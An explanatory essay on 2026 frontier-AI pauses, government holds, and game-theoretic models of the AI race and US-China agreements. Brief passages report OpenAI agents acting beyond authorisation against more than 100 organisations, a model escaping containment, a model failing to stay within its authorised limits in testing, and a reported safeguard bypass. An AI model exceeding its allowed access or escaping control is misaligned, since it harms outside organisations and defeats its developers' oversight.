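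OpenAI's shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra may prove the most expensive interruption. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan for a public release in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. It is unclear when, or whether, the model will come out. According to Grande (2026), the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both cited such decisions to hold models back when they renewed their calls for tighter rules at the end of November.

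This is the best example from AI so far of the technical argument. OpenAI had a more capable model and couldn't sell it because it hadn't solved an alignment problem. Earlier research that solved it would have brought the release forward. But OpenAI already had a strong commercial reason to do that research, and either it didn't do enough or the problem was too hard.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

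Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for a different reason. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an order, signed by Howard Lutnick, that required an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

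The government's reasons for acting are less clear. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* describes a broader fear that foreign adversaries would use the models for cyberattacks. That account fits Lutnick's reference, when he withdrew the order, to "diversion risks" his department had evaluated.

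Politics may have contributed. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* describes the resulting tension as a likely factor. If so, some of the loss came from one of the company's own safety policies rather than a lack of safety work.

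On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, it lifted the remaining controls after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of national security concerns. Fable 5's customers had been without the model for about 19 days.

Before the launch, US and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Decoder, American officials did not object when Anthropic told them it planned to release the model. More testing therefore probably would not have prevented the suspension. The episode is a poor example of how neglecting safety hurts a developer, and it weakens the claim that a careful developer earns the government's trust.

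### Holds under unstated criteria

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Altman publicly called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked "the government picking the customers". By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

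CNBC reported in July that officials had also begun to decide which organisations could use new models early (reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review and explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

The government finished writing the standards for this review in August but didn't publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was unclear even which models they covered. ARI claims the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".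 The named cases are too few to confirm "regularly", but secret standards also make it hard for outsiders to count the cases.

Critics on the left and right both describe the review as a licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly favour one company or political party with early access, though it accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the review "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks its informality makes it worse than a formal licence, because a company can't easily challenge a decision. Neither think tank has measured how much delay the system causes.

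The holds have also reduced how much independent testing some models get. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but didn't receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may make companies less confident that the centre judges models on technical grounds.

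These holds don't fit the trust argument well. The June holds came before the attack on Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its incidents, so public anger about accidents can't explain them. Officials were worried about what the models could do. Containment work makes accidents less likely, but a developer can make a model that is good at finding security flaws less alarming only by limiting who uses it or what it will do.

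Secret criteria also weaken the incentive to invest in safety, because a developer doesn't know which tests it must pass. Publishing the criteria might shorten the holds, as the FDA's guidelines shortened reviews of new medical devices. The government might still have to keep some details of its security tests confidential.

### How much the pauses slowed AI

The pauses have had little visible effect on measured progress. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15.

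A delay of a few weeks would be hard to see in this index. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days, during which the index would normally rise by about one point. The same model's score differs by 0.4 points between two editions of Epoch's table.

The index's September figures are also too early to show whether the autumn's failures will slow progress. OpenAI released Astra in early September, before its second pause and before it shelved GPT-6.1, and the effect of Anthropic's delayed training run will appear only when the resulting model comes out. The figures are still good evidence that the summer's failures didn't stop progress.

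The index also doesn't measure which models customers could use. Fable 5 was as capable as before during its suspension, but a hospital or programmer who relied on it had to switch to something else.

### Would prevention have been cheaper?

No one has published what it would have cost OpenAI to contain its agents properly before July, but its pauses give some idea of what containment would have been worth. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times. At that price, 11 days of computing costs about $1.1 billion. A 200-person security team at $1 million per person would cost $200 million a year. If an 11-day pause would leave those computers idle, the team would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a pause by at least 18 percentage points.

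OpenAI could have used many of its computers to serve customers with older models, though, instead of leaving them idle. If that recovered half of their value, the team would have to lower the chance by about 36 percentage points. The salaries and team size are also assumptions. The example shows that prevention could plausibly cost much less than a pause, but not that it would have in this case.

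The same work delays development much less if it happens alongside training. OpenAI's agents found the previously unknown flaws during an 11-day pause. The company could have run a similar exercise in the spring without stopping training, which would have used some staff time and computing power but lost few days of progress. However, by September it knew much more about what to look for.

More money might not have prevented every failure, either. OpenAI tightened its security in August, and another model still got out in September. Developers may not yet know how to contain such capable agents reliably, in which case early spending would have reduced the number of failures but not eliminated them.

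A developer's own losses are also only part of the damage. OpenAI lost training days, but it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each organisation may have had to check its systems and repair any damage it found.

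## Whether one company or country can afford caution alone

Other organisations bore the cost of checking their systems after OpenAI's failures, although OpenAI had taken the risks. Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an externality. A developer that ignores such costs will take more risk than is good for society, even if it correctly judges the danger to itself.

Suppose three rival developers are each worth $400 billion, and one of them can finish its next model a month sooner by skipping some tests. The earlier launch would earn it $3 billion but add a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt all three. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it has an expected net gain of $1 billion, but the expected loss for all three is $6 billion. If the $3 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from the other two, the industry gains nothing, and people outside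 the industry might lose far more.

Safety investment can therefore increase innovation as a whole and still cost the developer that pays for it its lead.

### A race for one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both parts of this problem, the shared danger and the customers taken from rivals. It reuses the scenario from Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In that scenario, a dangerous period begins once AI can automate software engineering.

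Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

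A developer will accept another month's delay only if the extra safety knowledge reduces the danger by enough. Under a common rule that binds all *N* developers, the reduction has to be at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. For a developer racing against the others, it has to be at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

The first term is larger than *r* because the developer ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. The second is the value of a better chance at the prize, where *κ* measures how much the prize depends on finishing early and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, the total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing developer therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the three would if they acted together.

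| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
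| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are again assumptions, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing developers would spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how much difference a common rule would make if companies raced that fast and the danger were that great, but it can't show how fast real companies race.

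The 69-month result is also extreme, because research would nearly stop for almost six years. If the rule could add only a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. The rule maximises the developers' own profits, so it leaves out customers who would wait longer for better AI and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

Competition matters less if the danger is smaller. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points. To accept a month's delay, a racing developer then requires about seven times as much added safety as the group would, instead of 33 times. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5–10%. Below about 12%, impatience alone would make developers in the model go at least as fast as they do in the race, even without a prize.

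### When everyone must spend more on safety

A government might require more safety research without limiting speed. If every developer in Gan's model has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times as much as before, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

The safety requirement achieves less than it could because developers respond by racing faster. They raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 75%. The other 25% goes to safety, so none is left for customers, which no real company could sustain for long. This can happen in the model because revenue earned during the race doesn't count towards a developer's payoff. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much of the requirement's benefit developers would cancel out.

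Restraint by a single developer does even less. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only a little, from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points, to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. It would still be very valuable to everyone else, but by the model's formulas, the careful developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%.

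### When rivals can watch each other

Each developer in Gan's model chooses one speed and keeps to it, so none can reward a rival for slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by modelling two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger until a company gets ahead of that knowledge, after which a disaster could end both companies' profits.

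Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 8% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 4%, and safety advances at half that speed. If both race, each company's profits grow by 4% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety, they grow by 2%. If one slows alone, its profits don't grow. Compared with both racing, slowing together therefore lowers each company's profit growth by 2 points, while slowing alone lowers it by 4.

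In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever a company is ahead of safety, and these two costs are the thresholds. If the risk is below 2%, the companies can't sustain a slower pace. If it is above 4%, racing can't last, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't. Between 2% and 4%, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

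A credible agreement would help most in that middle range, but secrecy also does the most damage there, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could prevent this by revealing progress on unreleased models.

The companies in the model care only about lost profits, so a company that also cared about harm to the public would slow down more readily. Safety knowledge in the model advances at the same rate whatever anyone spends on it, so the model can show when companies would wait for safety research, but not whether they would pay for it.

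In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and studies two companies that can't restart once they have stopped. If neither trusts the other to be rational, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, endless racing becomes unlikely.

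Letting companies see sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help at first, because each may prefer to wait for the other to go first. Stopping first becomes a good choice only when the rival would find out soon enough to follow almost immediately. Inspections that report every few months might therefore do less good than their designers expect.

### Commitments that companies can refuse

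A rule that punishes all risk-taking can also stop companies from taking worthwhile risks. Suppose skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. In the model used in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), companies as a group do better without precautions if the chance of disaster is below one third. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better with precautions, but competition leads companies to skip them. Above 78%, companies take precautions without being told to.

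A regulator who doesn't know the risk can't tell which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore model a safety agreement that companies can choose to join. The punishment for breaking it slows a company's development and applies only to members. In simulations, companies keep taking risks when the danger is low and take fewer in the middle range. Members take precautions only when their rival has also joined, so a company gains little by staying out to exploit their caution. If the punishment is weak, though, some companies join and then break the agreement.

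This is a good argument for binding promises over blanket penalties when a disaster mainly hurts the company that causes it. In the model, a disaster destroys only the careless company's gains. If a disaster could destroy everyone's gains, a company that refused to join would endanger all the others, and letting it refuse would be much harder to defend.

### A dropped pledge and a voluntary accord

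In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development, whatever its rivals did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Gan's model predicts this of a company whose rivals won't stop. Yet later in the year Anthropic delayed its main training run by at least six weeks without waiting for others to do the same. The length of the delay probably explains much of the difference. If three developers are level, the model's formula implies that a six-week delay lowers one developer's chance of the prize from 33% to about 31%, while a one-year delay lowers it to 17%. So a developer can delay briefly on its own with little loss, but it could lose almost all of its chance by promising to stop for as long as necessary.

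On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

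The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

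Gan concludes from the model that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. The audits could make models safer by leading companies to do more safety work. The fall from 75% to 53.6% shows what a very large increase in that work might do. It doesn't predict the accord's effect, because the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work.

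The audits also do little to help rivals trust each other. Each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. OpenAI therefore can't use an audit of Anthropic to check whether Anthropic has slowed down. The regular meetings might help more, if the companies use them to share what their unreleased models can do.

According to the accord's text, its steps might later become law. An opinion article in Financial Express argues that if every frontier developer has to follow the same rules, safety stops being a competitive disadvantage. That is mostly true among developers in one country, although a fixed cost is still a bigger burden for a small company. Safety would still be a disadvantage when competing with developers in other countries that the law doesn't reach.

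### How far behind China is

At the signing, Trump gave the simplest version of the argument about China: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." A stronger version applies even if more than one country can win. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models may come from companies that American safety rules can't reach. The United States would then have given up some of the benefits of AI without making the world much safer.

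How soon that could happen depends on the size of the American lead. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese companies also make the strongest open models. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its best open model scored 46 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58.

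A gap of 12 points is hard to convert into months, because the leading score rose by five points that September. These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. American developers held back some of their strongest models in 2026, so their real lead may be longer, unless Chinese developers did the same.

American export controls are one reason for the gap. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how limits on advanced chips since October 2022 have made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable. It adds that the controls may have increased the appeal of models that people can run and adapt themselves, the kind Chinese companies now publish. The controls may therefore have slowed China's developers while helping their models to spread.

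Openness creates a similar conflict for the United States. In Gan's model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings on capabilities at once, because nobody could get ahead. But Chinese developers could read those findings too, so a policy that ended the race between American companies could shorten the country's lead over China.

### Spending a lead on safety

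A country that is ahead can reply that it can stay ahead without going at full speed. It can use some of its lead to make its models safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that a lead may last longer than it first appears, because a country that is six months behind may make much of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

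Let *u* be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, a leader that halts completely stays ahead for its original lead multiplied by

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

If four fifths of the follower's progress is copied, *u* is 4 and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. If half is copied, the lead lasts just over eight months, and if none is, only six. Nobody has measured this share for China. Gan takes the six-month lead and its 12-month duration from the AI Futures Project and works backwards to find how much copying would make the lead last that long.

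With those assumptions, a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. Both results depend on the danger ending everywhere once the first country gets through the dangerous period, perhaps because it can then protect the rest of the world. If each country stays dangerous until it finishes its own development, even a two-year joint pause leaves the chance at 79%.

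A lead of a few months also runs out quickly. If Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days applied twice a year and stopped American progress completely each time, it would use up four to six months of the lead every year. A seven-month lead would then last 14 to 21 months. In practice the lead would last longer, because safety work and some other research would continue and Chinese developers would have less to copy. But Gan calculates that a follower that obtained as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

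The leader has another reason to pause early. Gan finds that some domestic rules make the leader safer but raise the risk worldwide, because they slow the leader down late, when the follower can catch up using very capable but less safe models.

### What an agreement with China would need

The two countries could pause for longer together than alone, but only if each could catch the other cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating worse than complying, on average. A country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, which may be too often for a government that fears losing permanently.

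Such an agreement also gets harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to overtake the leader. That time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. It lasts about 32 months if inspections cost half as much, and never begins if they cost twice as much. Gan had no evidence for how much each country values winning, so the dates are much less reliable than the general pattern.

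Governments could start preparing without agreeing to a pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they track AI chips, invest in ways to monitor them, and exchange information about where large data centres are and what unreleased models can do. This would help each side judge how close the other was to a dangerous system, and might build enough trust for inspections later.

The United States and China have taken a smaller step. On 25 September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but officials can't use it to find out whether the other country is secretly training a stronger model.
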